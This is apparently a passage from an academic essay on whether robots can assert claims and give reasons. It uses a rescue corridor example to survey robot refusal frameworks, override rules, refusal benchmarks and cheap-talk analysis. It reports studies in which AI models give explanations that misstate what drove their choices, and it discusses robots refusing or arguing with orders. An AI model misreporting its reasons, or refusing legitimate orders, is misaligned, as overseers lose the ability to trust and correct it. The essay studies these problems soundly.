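Sparrow and Flenady's argument runs as follows:

1. To assert something is to take responsibility for it.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
3. So a machine cannot assert anything, and its outputs are not testimony.
4. So a machine's outputs justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.

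The link between assertion and responsibility is plausible for people. If a rescuer radios that A is failing and her colleagues learn that she never looked, they can blame her and will stop relying on her. But a speaker can be responsible for a claim in two senses. She is answerable for it if others can challenge it and expect her to defend, correct or withdraw it. She is morally responsible if she deserves blame or punishment when it is careless or false. Sparrow and Flenady conflate the two in a list of consequences that ranges from criticism and shame to formal punishment for professional errors. A robot could meet some of the demands of answerability. For example, it could withdraw a warning that a second sensor contradicted, and the team could stop relying on the robot if its warnings were often wrong. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that the team would then only be recalibrating an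 instrument. Brandom also requires a speaker to recognise other people's authority to challenge her, and it is unclear whether a robot that revises an estimate in response to an objection does this.

A robot can act on what it asserts better than a chatbot can. Sparrow and Flenady point out that ChatGPT can report that a red thing is coloured but cannot stop at a red light or be responsible for failing to. The corridor robot can stop, and if it warns that the ceiling is failing, stays out of A and plans a route through B, it acts on its own warning, unlike the child who announces the fire. The objection remains that nobody can blame the robot if it gets this wrong.

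Sparrow and Flenady share the near-consensus among philosophers that machines cannot be morally responsible, but their argument for it is more contentious. They hold that responsibility makes sense only for beings that could feel remorse and suffer punishment. They add that people learn to recognise such feelings in expressive faces and bodies, so nobody could tell whether a machine that looked like a filing cabinet felt remorse. They accept that many readers will reject this argument, and say that any other argument for the same conclusion would serve them equally well. One such argument could start from Miller's view that robots cannot act for the sake of moral considerations.

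Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that an entity without consciousness could act, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons, and so could be morally responsible. If she is right, the claim that no machine could ever be responsible is doubtful. But a rescue robot with a strain sensor and a route planner gives little sign of having the capacities she says this requires. The premise that a machine cannot be responsible is therefore much safer as a claim about the corridor robot than about every possible machine.

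The weakest step is the last one. Even if the robot can't assert anything, its warning may still be good evidence.

### Evidence without testimony

Brandom himself allows for this. He imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, but the parrot is only working as a measuring instrument, like a photocell. When a person says that something is red, others can use the claim itself as a premise in their own reasoning. With the parrot, they have only the fact that it squawked and its record of squawking at the right times. Sparrow and Flenady think that AI outputs are like the squawks.

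The corridor calculation treated the warning in this way, relying on the sensor's error rates without requiring the robot to mean anything. A smoke alarm likewise supplies a good reason to leave a building without telling anyone anything in Brandom's sense. So a robot may supply a reason even if it cannot give one in that sense. The strain counts against A, and the robot brings it to the attention of the commander, who can weigh it.

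Sparrow and Flenady would answer that the commander is really relying on people. In their view, somebody has nearly always vouched for a machine before anyone uses it, so the gap is easy to miss. An engineer tested the strain sensor and published its error rates, and the commander believes the engineer. They also accept that someone can learn to rely on a machine by watching it over time, but that person is then responsible for relying on it.

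This reply is right that people have to answer for what the team does with a warning, but it claims too much about evidence. Suppose the sensor's manufacturer has closed and nobody will answer for the device, but the rescue service's logs confirm its error rates. The commander should still choose B after a warning, because the logs make the warning evidence. If trusting the logs counts as vouching for the sensor, then vouching for a machine means little more than relying on good evidence about it.

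An exchange with the robot would still lack some of what an exchange with a human engineer offers. If an engineer reports that the beam is shearing, the commander can infer much that the report didn't cover, such as whether a prop would help, and ask the engineer to confirm it. A robot that uses a language model can also answer the question about the prop, but its record with warnings only shows how good it is at warnings, so its answers about props need a separate record. The next section looks at systems that can hold such conversations, and later parts of the discussion consider how far to trust claims that nobody can check.

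Nobody on the robot's side of the exchange can answer for a mistake, either. Sparrow and Flenady borrow the philosopher John McDowell's distinction between justifying a claim and excusing oneself for having made it. A commander who says afterwards "the machine said so" offers an excuse. To justify her choice, she would have to give her grounds for thinking the sensor reliable. Sparrow and Flenady also warn against making people answer for outputs they never endorsed and could not check. A radio operator who only relays the robot's warnings could end up in that position. Sparrow and Flenady do not require the person who vouches for a machine to understand all its workings. It may be enough that someone whose peers respect her judgment has watched it work reliably. Others can later withdraw their acceptance, much as a judge can revise an earlier ruling.

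The robot may also lack the standing to insist on a reply. Stahl noted that people often feel entitled to reasons, and a human rescuer who reported a failing ceiling could fairly complain if the commander ignored her. *Robot rights in joint action* (Löhr, 2022) uses thought experiments to argue that people who collaborate with a robot may have to grant it the kind of entitlements that partners in joint action have, even if it feels nothing. Miller would disagree, because he thinks robots do not take part in joint action at all. Whoever is right, the commander in the corridor has a reason to reply, because the robot can give her better advice if she tells it about the second crew.

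### Whether robots act for reasons

Another doubt is whether a robot acts for reasons. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why someone behaves in a certain way from the reasons for which they act. If someone misses a lecture because they overslept, oversleeping is the reason why they missed it, but not a consideration they acted on. If they see a doctor because they keep oversleeping, they are acting on that consideration.

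There are always reasons why a robot does what it does. Sandis says its programming supplies the structuring cause of its behaviour and its surroundings supply the triggering cause. In the corridor, these are the preset limit and the strain that exceeded it. He asks whether a robot can also act in the light of considerations that it takes to favour its action. He thinks this matters if machines are to make important decisions for people, because those decisions should be made for reasons.

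*Can Affordances Be Reasons* distinguishes three kinds of reason. An explanatory reason explains why someone did something, a motivating reason is one they acted on, and a justifying reason counts in favour of doing it, whether or not they acted on it. Suppose the sensor is faulty and the robot halts because of dust, without noticing a crack across the ceiling. The dust is the explanatory reason for the halt, and the crack is a justifying reason. In these terms, Sandis is asking whether a robot ever has motivating reasons.

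There may be a middle position. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* describes actions that respond intelligently to information and serve a purpose, although the agent is not necessarily aware of having reasons. Such an agent cares about the outcome but need not be able to care whether its action is reasonable. Someone who acts for reasons in the fuller sense is aware of them as reasons, and this awareness is part of what causes the action. The corridor robot easily fits the first description if pursuing a programmed goal counts as caring about an outcome. It is harder to say what would show that it fits the second. A program could represent the strain as a point against A and delete that point after receiving information that the reading came from another corridor, but a sceptic could say that this is only more elaborate information processing.

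*How Are Robots' Reasons for Action Grounded?* defends the sceptic's view. If someone keeps asking why an action is worth doing, the answers have to end somewhere, and the paper holds that they end in conscious feeling. A robot without consciousness therefore has reasons only through the experience of its programmers or users. The robot can calculate that B yields more rescues, but on this view rescues are worth making because they matter to people.

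The robot could still be useful to the commander. She already cares about the casualties but lacks the strain reading. Once she has it, she can act for that reason, even if the robot never could.

### When the stated reason is not the one that moved the robot

Suppose the robot says it stopped because of the strain, and the strain is high, but something else made it stop. Whether this matters depends on how the commander uses the statement. If the robot sends her a picture of a crack, she can judge the ceiling for herself, and it makes little difference whether the crack made the robot stop. The real cause can matter a great deal when she has to decide based on how reliable the robot is. For example, the robot might cite its good strain sensor when it stopped because of another detector, which gives so many false alarms that the order should stand despite its warning. The false explanation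 would lead her to apply the wrong error rates and choose B.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, argue that a robot's explanations must reflect how it actually reached its decision. They criticise methods that construct a plausible account of an opaque system after the event. They use an example from the philosophy of science, in which you can work out a flagpole's height from its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Likewise, an account of a robot may fit its behaviour without identifying what produced it.

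Arnold and colleagues want explanations to cover what caused an action, what purpose it served and which norms shaped it. They describe a patrol robot near Los Angeles whose job was to tell people not to litter. During a fight, a bystander pressed its buttons to try to reach the police, but the robot continued its patrol. An accurate account of the robot's purpose could have led the bystander to look for help elsewhere. They also consider it manipulative for a robot that hurts someone to say it was only trying to help if nothing in its design represents helping.

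Their solution is to build the norms into the robot in a form that it can cite. In an invented shop, a robot has to leave with as many items as it can, but it can afford either a watch or a pair of glasses and not both. It also has a rule against shoplifting, written in a logic that can refer to time:

∀x. G¬(holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x) ∧ leftStore)

The robot must never leave the store with any item *x* that it has not bought. In the formal rule, the symbol G means "now and at every later time". The rule has a higher priority than collecting items, so no number of extra items could make up for one theft. If the owner asks why the robot did not bring the watch as well as the glasses, the robot can cite the rule, and its answer will be true because it used the rule to decide what to do. Such explanations are much harder to get from a learned system whose norms are spread across millions of numerical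 weights.

Many such systems are language models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. If the model switches to that option, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that an earlier study by the AI company Anthropic found reasoning models faithful as little as 25% of the time for some types of hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so the test may exaggerate how often reasoning is unfaithful.

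A stronger test is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions with two possible answers. In one type of question, the model judged from a patient's details whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer about a similar patient whose details differed in at most two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The experiment used 7,000 such pairs of questions from seven datasets on health, business and ethics.

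Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outside observers lack.

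However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow the principle of not actively intervening. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, so its stated principle could not have decided both cases. The misleading explanations did not mostly concern sensitive characteristics, though. When models predicted people's incomes, the worst problems came with education and occupation, while changes of sex or race made no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have difficulty describing how they use the most relevant details.

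The commander could use the same test. If the robot stopped because of the strain, it should enter A once a prop has relieved the beam. If it still refuses, something else was stopping it. But the results come from yes-or-no questions about written descriptions, and the predictors were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also help people predict a model's answers and make them more confident, which could be dangerous when an explanation is misleading. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that one prompting method made explanations closer to human ones but less faithful, so how sensible an explanation sounds is a poor guide to whether it is true. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set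 of faithfulness tests.

Robots can also act against their own stated reasoning. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied driving programs that describe the road, justify a manoeuvre and then plan a path. They call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the program chose the path. They used an image generator to add a fallen cyclist to one scene. A program trained only to plan accurate paths wrote that it should slow down, but then planned to speed up.

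In about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany, the path this program planned matched its stated justification only 59% of the time. When Foutter and colleagues also rewarded consistency during training, the figure rose to 71%, while the error in the planned paths grew by about 4%. Another AI model rated the consistency, though its ratings usually matched those of human judges. In a harder test with 66 scenes containing artificial hazards, the improved program both described the hazard properly and responded to it in only about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three for the original program. Foutter and colleagues point out that consistency is weaker than faithfulness, because a program could choose its path in some other way and still write a justification that fits.

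*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested more directly whether a robot's written reasoning controls its movements. When the experimenters swapped one object for another in a simulated robot's instruction, its success rate fell. They then kept the faulty instruction but replaced the robot's reasoning with what it had written for the correct one. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success, so the reasoning did affect the robot's actions. When they corrupted the reasoning instead, performance suffered, mostly on tasks where only the wording showed what the goal was. A person who can edit such a robot's reasoning can therefore correct what it does, but can also make it do the wrong thing.

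## How a robot and a person exchange reasons about an order

A commander on the radio cannot edit the robot's reasoning, so she has to talk to it to change its decision. Roboticists have built several systems for such conversations, and the systems differ a good deal in how they use her answer.

### Five tests for an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, propose that a robot should accept an order only if it passes five tests. A failed test also gives the robot something to say. Applied to the order to enter corridor A, the tests look like this:

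| Test | Question | Possible reason for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the robot know how to search a corridor? | "I don't know how to do that." |
| Capacity | Can it climb the rubble at the entrance? | "The rubble is too high for me." |
| Priority and timing | Is it free to go now? | "I am still carrying a casualty." |
| Social role | Does its role oblige it to obey this speaker? | "Only the commander can send me in." |
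| Permissibility | Would entering break a rule? | "It is unsafe, because the ceiling may fail." |

The strain warning applies only to permissibility. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) expect few people to object when a robot refuses because it is unable or busy, so they mainly defend the tests for role and permissibility. Without these tests, a robot might follow a stranger down the street, or tear a board off a neighbour's fence when a contractor asks for one more floor plank.

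The 2015 program combines these two tests in one rule, in which α is the robot and φ is what the speaker wants:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts the goal if it is obligated to achieve it and has no permission to leave it undone. Obligations depend on roles, so a supervisor's wishes create them, except for some goals that only an administrator can set. The robot may refuse only actions that might harm an agent, including itself. When the robot rejects a goal, the program finds the fact responsible and states it in a sentence, using explanations that Briggs and Scheutz wrote by hand for each type of case.

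In a demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz, a small humanoid robot stands near the edge of a raised surface and a person tells it to walk forward. The robot starts to comply, but its sonar detects no surface ahead, so it refuses and gives that as its reason. When the person repeats the order, the robot already believes there is an edge ahead and immediately objects that walking is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it. The robot's rule that edges lead to harm allows exceptions, so it accepts this new information and walks when ordered again. The demonstration was a proof of concept, and Briggs and Scheutz had not yet tested the system with users.

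The safety principle needs a threshold to work in the corridor case. Without one, the robot would never enter corridor A, because A might fail even when the sensor gives no warning. The threshold could be a one-third chance of failure, above which B becomes the better corridor. The robot would then object after a warning and otherwise comply.

*Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) describes a later version that starts by checking whether the speaker has the authority to give the order. It is also more careful about replies, and accepts a fact it cannot verify only if it trusts the speaker. In one demonstration, a robot without rear sensors refuses to walk backwards. The person assures it that the area behind it is safe, but the robot rejects this because it does not trust the person. A rescue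 robot would need similar protection against mistaken or malicious bystanders, but it would have to trust the commander. She cannot see the strain on the beam, and if she radios that a crew has propped it, the robot may be unable to see the prop.

Scheutz and colleagues prefer short refusals. In another demonstration, a robot with its arms raised refuses to let go of a knife because doing so is "unsafe". It leaves out the intermediate step that the knife could hurt the person in front of it, which she can see for herself. But a commander told only that corridor A was unsafe would learn very little, since she already thought it had a one in five chance of failing.

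### Argument as a game with rules

*A study measuring the impact of shared decision making* (Azhar and Sklar, 2016) uses computational argumentation, a family of logical methods for working out which conclusions hold up against counterarguments. An argument consists of a conclusion and its support. For example, the robot might conclude that the team should take B, and support this by saying that the sensor has given a warning and A will therefore probably fail.

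The robot stores its own beliefs separately from its beliefs about what the person believes. It also keeps a public record, called a commitment store, of what each of them has said. It compares its own beliefs with those it attributes to the person to determine what type of dialogue to start, and it starts none if the beliefs agree.

| Situation | Type of dialogue | Example in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
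| One side has a belief and the other has none | Information-seeking | The commander asks for the strain on the second beam |
| Neither side knows | Inquiry | They try to work out whether a prop would relieve the beam |
| They disagree | Persuasion | The robot believes A will probably fail and the commander believes it will hold |

In a persuasion dialogue, the robot asserts that the team should take B. The commander can accept this, reject it or challenge it, and if challenged, the robot must state its support. Neither side may assert anything it cannot support from its own beliefs or from what the other has said. The commander can attack the support by reporting that the beam now has a prop, or attack the conclusion by arguing that the team should not take B because a second crew is already on its way there. Azhar and Sklar call an attack on the conclusion "undermining" and an attack on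 the support "rebuttal", the reverse of the usual terms.

A program called an argumentation engine then accepts the conclusion, rejects it or leaves it undecided. The dialogue ends when both sides accept the same proposition or run out of permitted moves. Earlier researchers proved that dialogues under these rules always end, but not that they end soon enough in an emergency such as a ceiling collapse. The robot revises its beliefs only after the dialogue ends, and it assumes that the person tells the truth.

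Azhar and Sklar tested the system in a treasure hunt. A robot searched an arena that its human partner could not see, and it had too little energy to visit every room. The team won points for correctly identifying objects in the robot's pictures and lost points for mistakes. Sixty people, nearly all undergraduates, each played with two robots. One robot, Mary, went to the rooms the person chose, in the order they chose. The other, Fiona, made its own plan and discussed any differences with the person before moving. Fiona and the person also had to agree on what the pictures showed. Half the participants played with Mary first, and half with Fiona. Twenty-seven worked with physical robots and the rest with simulated ones.

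Teams took longer to decide with Fiona (F = 55.3), but the robot then finished sooner (F = 24.3) and travelled a shorter distance (F = 27.3), and the teams scored more points (F = 15.0). The F statistic compares the difference between the two modes with the variation within each mode, and values above 6.86 were significant at the 1% level here. Participants also trusted Fiona more and found it easier to work with. They did not report significantly more mental effort, which surprised Azhar and Sklar. Most preferred Fiona even for simple tasks.

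The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dialogue, however. Fiona had a route planner that worked out an efficient order for visiting the rooms, while people working with Mary had to judge this by eye from a map. The shorter routes may be due to the planner. A third robot that displayed its route without discussing it would have helped to separate the effect of the planner from that of the dialogue.

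The dialogue could also be limited. In Azhar and Sklar's example, the robot wants to visit rooms 4, 5, 6 and 3 in that order, and the person has chosen 3, 4, 6 and 5. The person can click to agree, disagree or ask why. This person asks why, learns that the robot's route has a lower cost, and agrees. If the person had clicked "disagree", the robot would have followed the person's route. Azhar and Sklar let the person decide because the law holds a human responsible for what a robot does. But none of the three buttons let the person give a reason, so disagreeing could change the robot's route without giving the robot any reason to think the new route was better.

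### The smallest change to the commander's map

When a commander's outdated map makes a sound plan look wrong, model reconciliation, the method that Chakraborti and colleagues tested, looks for changes to her picture of the site that would make the plan look best to her too. Let π<sub>R</sub> be the robot's plan, M<sub>H</sub> the commander's model of the situation and C(π, M) the cost of a plan π in a model M. The robot looks for a set of changes E such that

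C(π<sub>R</sub>, M<sub>H</sub> + E) = min<sub>π</sub> C(π, M<sub>H</sub> + E).

An explanation is complete if, once she has made the changes, no other plan looks better to her. It is also minimally complete if no smaller set of changes would be enough.

The robot's map may differ from the commander's in dozens of places, such as a jammed door or a flooded stairwell. Plans are compared by how many of the five casualties they are expected to leave behind. On the commander's information, that number is 2.6 for A and 3 for B. Adding the strain warning raises the number for A to 4.08, so the warning alone is a minimally complete explanation for taking B. Listing every difference would also work, but it could make the one that matters hard to notice. Chakraborti and colleagues also consider explanations that cover only the actions in the robot's plan. Here that means entering B, which the commander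 already knows to be sound, so she would learn nothing new and would still prefer A.

The smallest explanation can be misleading, though. Suppose a prop has undone the damage that prompted the warning, so A is worth 2.4 rescues again, and the robot has found a third casualty in B, which is now worth 3. The robot could justify B by mentioning only the third casualty. It could also mention only the warning, which would make B look better on the commander's old map. Each explanation is a single true fact, so the two are equally good under the definition. But the warning alone would leave her believing that A is dangerous, and if she then heard about the prop, she would switch back to A. Chakraborti and colleagues define a stricter type, the minimally monotonic explanation, which has to remain valid when the robot explains further plans. In this example, only the explanation that mentions the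 third casualty would meet that standard.

A robot can avoid explaining itself by doing what the person expects, which in the corridor means silently entering A. Chakraborti and colleagues measured how much this raises the cost of a plan in a simulated search. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed explanations with an average of 2.5 changes. Plans that already looked best to the person needed no explanation but had a cost of 16.

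They also ran two studies with people. In one, 22 participants played the robot and justified 12 routes each by marking up a teammate's faulty map. Twelve participants only had to show that each route was correct and the best available, and they mostly listed every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Some participants added information the method does not provide, such as a comparison with a route the teammate might have expected.

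In the other study, 27 participants acted as the commander and decided whether each of the robot's routes was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one, and each explanation they requested deducted 5. Participants who asked for explanations mostly answered correctly. They asked for one about a third of the time even when the route was the best on their own map, which Chakraborti and colleagues attribute to caution and the difficulty of checking routes. The instructions included a 400-point penalty for approving an impossible route, but the robot never proposed one. The study therefore shows that true explanations help people recognise good plans, but not whether people would notice if the robot's map were the faulty one.

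### What the commander's answer can change

The methods differ most in how they handle a reply. Suppose the robot has objected to corridor A and the commander gives one of these answers:

| Commander's answer | Five tests | Argumentation dialogue | Model reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a prop under the beam now." | The robot drops its objection if its rules allow this exception and it trusts her | The robot can accept this as an attack on its support | The robot's model stays the same |
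| "A second crew is on its way to B." | The robot still objects, because A is still unsafe | The robot can accept this as an attack on its conclusion | The robot's model stays the same |
| "Enter A anyway." | The robot refuses again | The robot follows her plan | The method does not cover this |

Model reconciliation therefore only informs or persuades the commander. Under the five tests, she can change the robot's decision by showing that the danger has gone, but not by giving a reason to accept the danger. The argumentation system allows both in principle, although the buttons in the treasure hunt did not.

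Briggs and colleagues clearly want robots to understand reasons for accepting a danger. They rewrite a scene from Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", in which engineers on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium. In their version, the robot reports that vapours at the site would probably damage it. The engineer doesn't deny the danger but replies that the people at the base may die without the selenium, and the robot agrees to go. A corridor robot that could accept such a reason would drop its objection to A on hearing about the second crew, even though the ceiling was no safer. Model reconciliation already relies on a planner that can compare such options, so a natural extension would be to update the robot's model with the commander's news.

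### Which refusals a user may override

If the robot and the user still disagree after exchanging reasons, one of them has to have the final say. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* proposes that every refusal should come with reasons the user can contest, and that the type of reason should determine whether she can override the refusal. To override it, she would have to show that she has the authority and accept liability for the result. If the robot refused because the order breaks a norm, she would also have to argue the point with the robot.

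| Ground for refusal | Can the user override it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No | There is no food in the house for a sandwich |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes | The robot will not walk its blind owner into the path of a car |
| Unsafe for the environment, including other people | No | An industrial robot would endanger nearby workers |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency | A passenger tells a robot taxi to drive off-road |
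| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | A user asks for phishing emails or an illegal U-turn |
| Inefficient | In an emergency | Another robot will clean the spill later |

The entry on the user's own safety conflicts with the paper's discussion of the guide robot, according to which nobody should be able to order a robot to do something that would cause direct and serious harm to the user or anyone else. To argue for allowing an override, the paper later uses the example of a surgeon who considers a risky approach necessary. Unlike the surgeon, who understands the risk, the blind owner may not know that a car is coming. A better rule would let people accept a danger to themselves only after the robot has told them what the danger is.

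Letting users override refusals of unethical orders is harder to defend. The paper argues that machines are tools that extend a person's will, so a person who understands that an order breaks a norm and accepts liability should be able to insist on it. But the recipients of phishing emails lose their money whether or not someone accepts liability. The paper denies users an override when nearby workers are in danger because the workers cannot consent to the risk in the way an operator can, but the recipients of phishing emails have not consented either. A robot could also reasonably classify many orders as either unethical or dangerous to others, so whether the user could override its refusal would depend on which label it chose.

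The case is better for letting users override some refusals made on legal or ethical grounds, because a robot's rules can be too rigid. In the paper's example, a passenger who needs to reach a hospital quickly forces a taxi to make an illegal U-turn, which seems reasonable if the road is clear. It doesn't follow that a user should be able to insist on every unethical order.

The table also gives an unwelcome result in the corridor. If the robot refuses to lead the team into A because the ceiling may fall on the two rescuers, the commander cannot override the refusal, because the danger is to people other than her. She could override it in an emergency if the robot were protecting only itself. Yet nearly a third of the warnings are false, and the rescuers, unlike bystanders, can hear about the danger and agree to face it. Whether a user can override a refusal should depend on who would be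 harmed and whether they have knowingly accepted the risk.

### A benchmark for robots that say no

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) describes a simulation that tests how well programs decide when to refuse orders. The simulated robot receives a series of orders, each safe or risky, and has only a noisy estimate of the risk. It can comply, refuse in one of four styles, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. The simulation also tracks the trust and mood of a simulated user. It rewards progress on the task, gives the largest penalties for harm and gives smaller ones for refusing.

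A robot that always complied caused harm on 70% of the risky orders. One that refused whenever its risk estimate passed a fixed threshold reduced this to 26%. Four programs that learned by trial and error caused harm on less than 2%, but they did worse with unfamiliar types of user and other changes to the simulation:

| Program | Harm, familiar conditions | Harm, changed conditions | Refusals per episode, familiar | Refusals per episode, changed |
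|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 1.7% | 9.9% | 14.2 | 27.9 |
| Learner with memory | 1.9% | 11.4% | 16.6 | 25.5 |
| Learner barred from complying with high-risk orders | 1.3% | 8.3% | 15.6 | 31.2 |
| Learner trained with a limit on harm | 1.5% | 8.9% | 16.9 | 30.1 |

All four refused far more often under the changed conditions but still caused more harm. When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed the options to ask for clarification and propose alternatives, the standard learner's harm rate rose from 1.7% to 5% in familiar conditions. Its F1 score, which falls when a robot refuses unnecessarily or fails to refuse when it should, dropped from 0.81 to 0.46.

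This supports letting the corridor robot ask a question or propose B. But the simulation partly builds in the benefit of asking, because each request for clarification automatically halves the noise in the robot's risk estimate, whereas a real commander may not know the answer. The standard for a justified refusal also depends partly on the simulated user's trust and mood, which don't affect how safe a real ceiling is.

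Kuzmenko and Shvai also asked 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, to rate written scenes, such as one in which a supervisor orders a robot to lift a crate that exceeds its rated capacity. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern, and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer alternative. All ten scenes involved clearly risky orders, so the participants could see that the robot was right to refuse, unlike a commander who has not seen the strain reading.

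### How people respond to a robot that argues

People may drop an order when a robot protests, even if the protest tells them nothing relevant to their decision. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which participants told a small humanoid robot to knock down towers of coloured cans, including a red one they had just seen it finish building. When they ordered it to knock down the red tower, it protested, and if they kept insisting it began to show distress. It would obey after three repeated requests. Nearly all participants who chose the red tower while others were still standing responded to the first protest by sending the robot to another tower, and between a third and a half of participants ended the task while the robot was still refusing. Similar effects appeared with a robot that did not look human and with protests in text. A hidden operator controlled the robots, which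 did no moral reasoning.

This suggests that the corridor team's commander might well stop and reconsider if the robot objected. But the participants gave way to a display of distress, which would be just as moving if the warning were false.

The wording of a refusal also affects how people judge the robot. In another study by the same group, 58 people watched videos of a robot teaching two people to play the board game Battleship. One player left the room, and the other asked the robot either to give a hint or to check the absent player's wallet for money. The robot replied with a rebuke or with a question, such as whether the player should really be asking for this. Participants thought the rebuke was too harsh a reply to the request for a hint, and they liked the robot less for it. They thought the question was too mild a reply to the request about the wallet, though the evidence for this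 was weaker.

The commander did not have the reading when she ordered the team into corridor A, so she did nothing wrong and a rebuke would be out of place. Briggs and colleagues also think a robot should consider whether the speaker knew that an order broke a norm. But a polite "Are you sure about corridor A?" would not be enough, because it doesn't tell her about the strain. Briggs and colleagues also cite evidence that asking for clarification about an immoral order, instead of refusing it, can have a bad influence on the speaker and bystanders. Questions are therefore better suited to orders that may stem from missing information than to orders that are plainly wrong.

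*Will humans mutually deliberate with social robots?* (2014) describes three arguments with robots from one study. One ended with acceptance of the robot as arbitrator, one with rejection of its standing to take part, and one with an agreement to disagree. The examples show that these outcomes can happen, but not how often. The first two would be risky in the corridor. A commander who let the robot arbitrate might forget to mention the second crew, and one who dismissed it as a mere machine might ignore a warning that is probably right. If the team agreed to disagree about the ceiling, it would still have to choose a corridor.

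In *A New Theory of Robot Conflict and Compromise*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues propose that the course of a conflict between a person and a robot depends on how the person thinks of the robot. Someone who sees it as an advanced tool tends to have technical disagreements with it, and will compromise if she trusts its performance. Someone who sees it as a humanlike teammate with a mind of its own tends to understand the disagreement as a personal story, and resolving it then depends on trust in the relationship. For example, a commander of the first type might ask how often the robot's sensor gives false alarms, and the sensor's error rates would answer her. A commander of the second type might wonder whether the robot was being timid or trying to undermine her, and the error rates might do little to satisfy her.

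Matthews and colleagues explored ways of studying both types of conflict in a project on assessing threats. For technical disagreements, they use a statistical method called the Brunswik lens model to estimate how much weight the person and the robot each give to the available cues. In the corridor, it might show that the commander relied on how solid the ceiling looked, while the robot relied on the strain in the beam. The commander and the robot could then discuss which cue better predicts a collapse. For conflicts over how to interpret a whole situation, Matthews and colleagues use immersive simulations in which people talk to the robot in ordinary language.

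## Relying on information that people cannot check

The commander and the robot can discuss whether the strain in a beam or the look of a ceiling better predicts a collapse, but she still can't tell whether the robot has read the strain correctly. She can ask which beam it measured and how often its warnings are wrong, but those answers come from the robot too. In the end, she has to decide whether to believe the warning. If she never believes it, the sensor is useless, but if she always does, the team will take B after hearing "A will probably fail" just as it would after the command "take B", and the people are in effect obeying the robot.

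She can still weigh the warning against her news of the second crew, but she has to decide how much to rely on the warning, whether or not it counts as testimony in Sparrow and Flenady's sense. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which the better-informed party may want something different from what the decision-maker wants.

### Claims that cost nothing to make

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed what economists now call cheap talk. An informed speaker sends a message to a listener, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The speaker can send any message, true or false, without expense or penalty, and the listener cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel showed that such messages are informative only to the extent that the two parties' interests align.

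Suppose the team must decide what share of its props to set up before entering a corridor. The ceiling needs a share *x*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the robot knows *x*. The commander wants to use exactly *x*, but the robot's makers have built it to aim for slightly more, *x* + *b*. If she took its figures literally, it would add *b* to each one. If she then subtracted *b*, it would add more, so she would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

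Rough messages can still work. If each side's loss grows with the square of the error, the number of distinct messages that can be informative is at most the largest whole number *N* for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

When *b* is 0.01, the robot can usefully distinguish seven levels. When *b* is 0.1, it can distinguish only two, "less than 0.3" and "more than 0.3", and the commander responds by setting up 0.15 or 0.65 of the props, respectively. At exactly 0.3, the robot's preferred amount is 0.4, which is halfway between her two responses, so it gains nothing by sending the wrong message. When *b* is 0.25 or more, no message gives her any information.

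The choice between two corridors tolerates much larger differences. Suppose the makers fear lawsuits and have built the robot to treat a collapse with the team inside as equivalent to losing *D* further casualties. After a warning, it prefers B whatever the value of *D*. When the sensor is quiet, it prefers A as long as

(2.16 − 0.02*D*) / 0.74 > 2,

which holds if *D* is below 34. A robot with a *D* of 20 is far more cautious than a commander who counts only rescues, but it has no reason to mislead her. One with a *D* of 40 would want B every time and would always warn, so a commander who knew this would ignore it.

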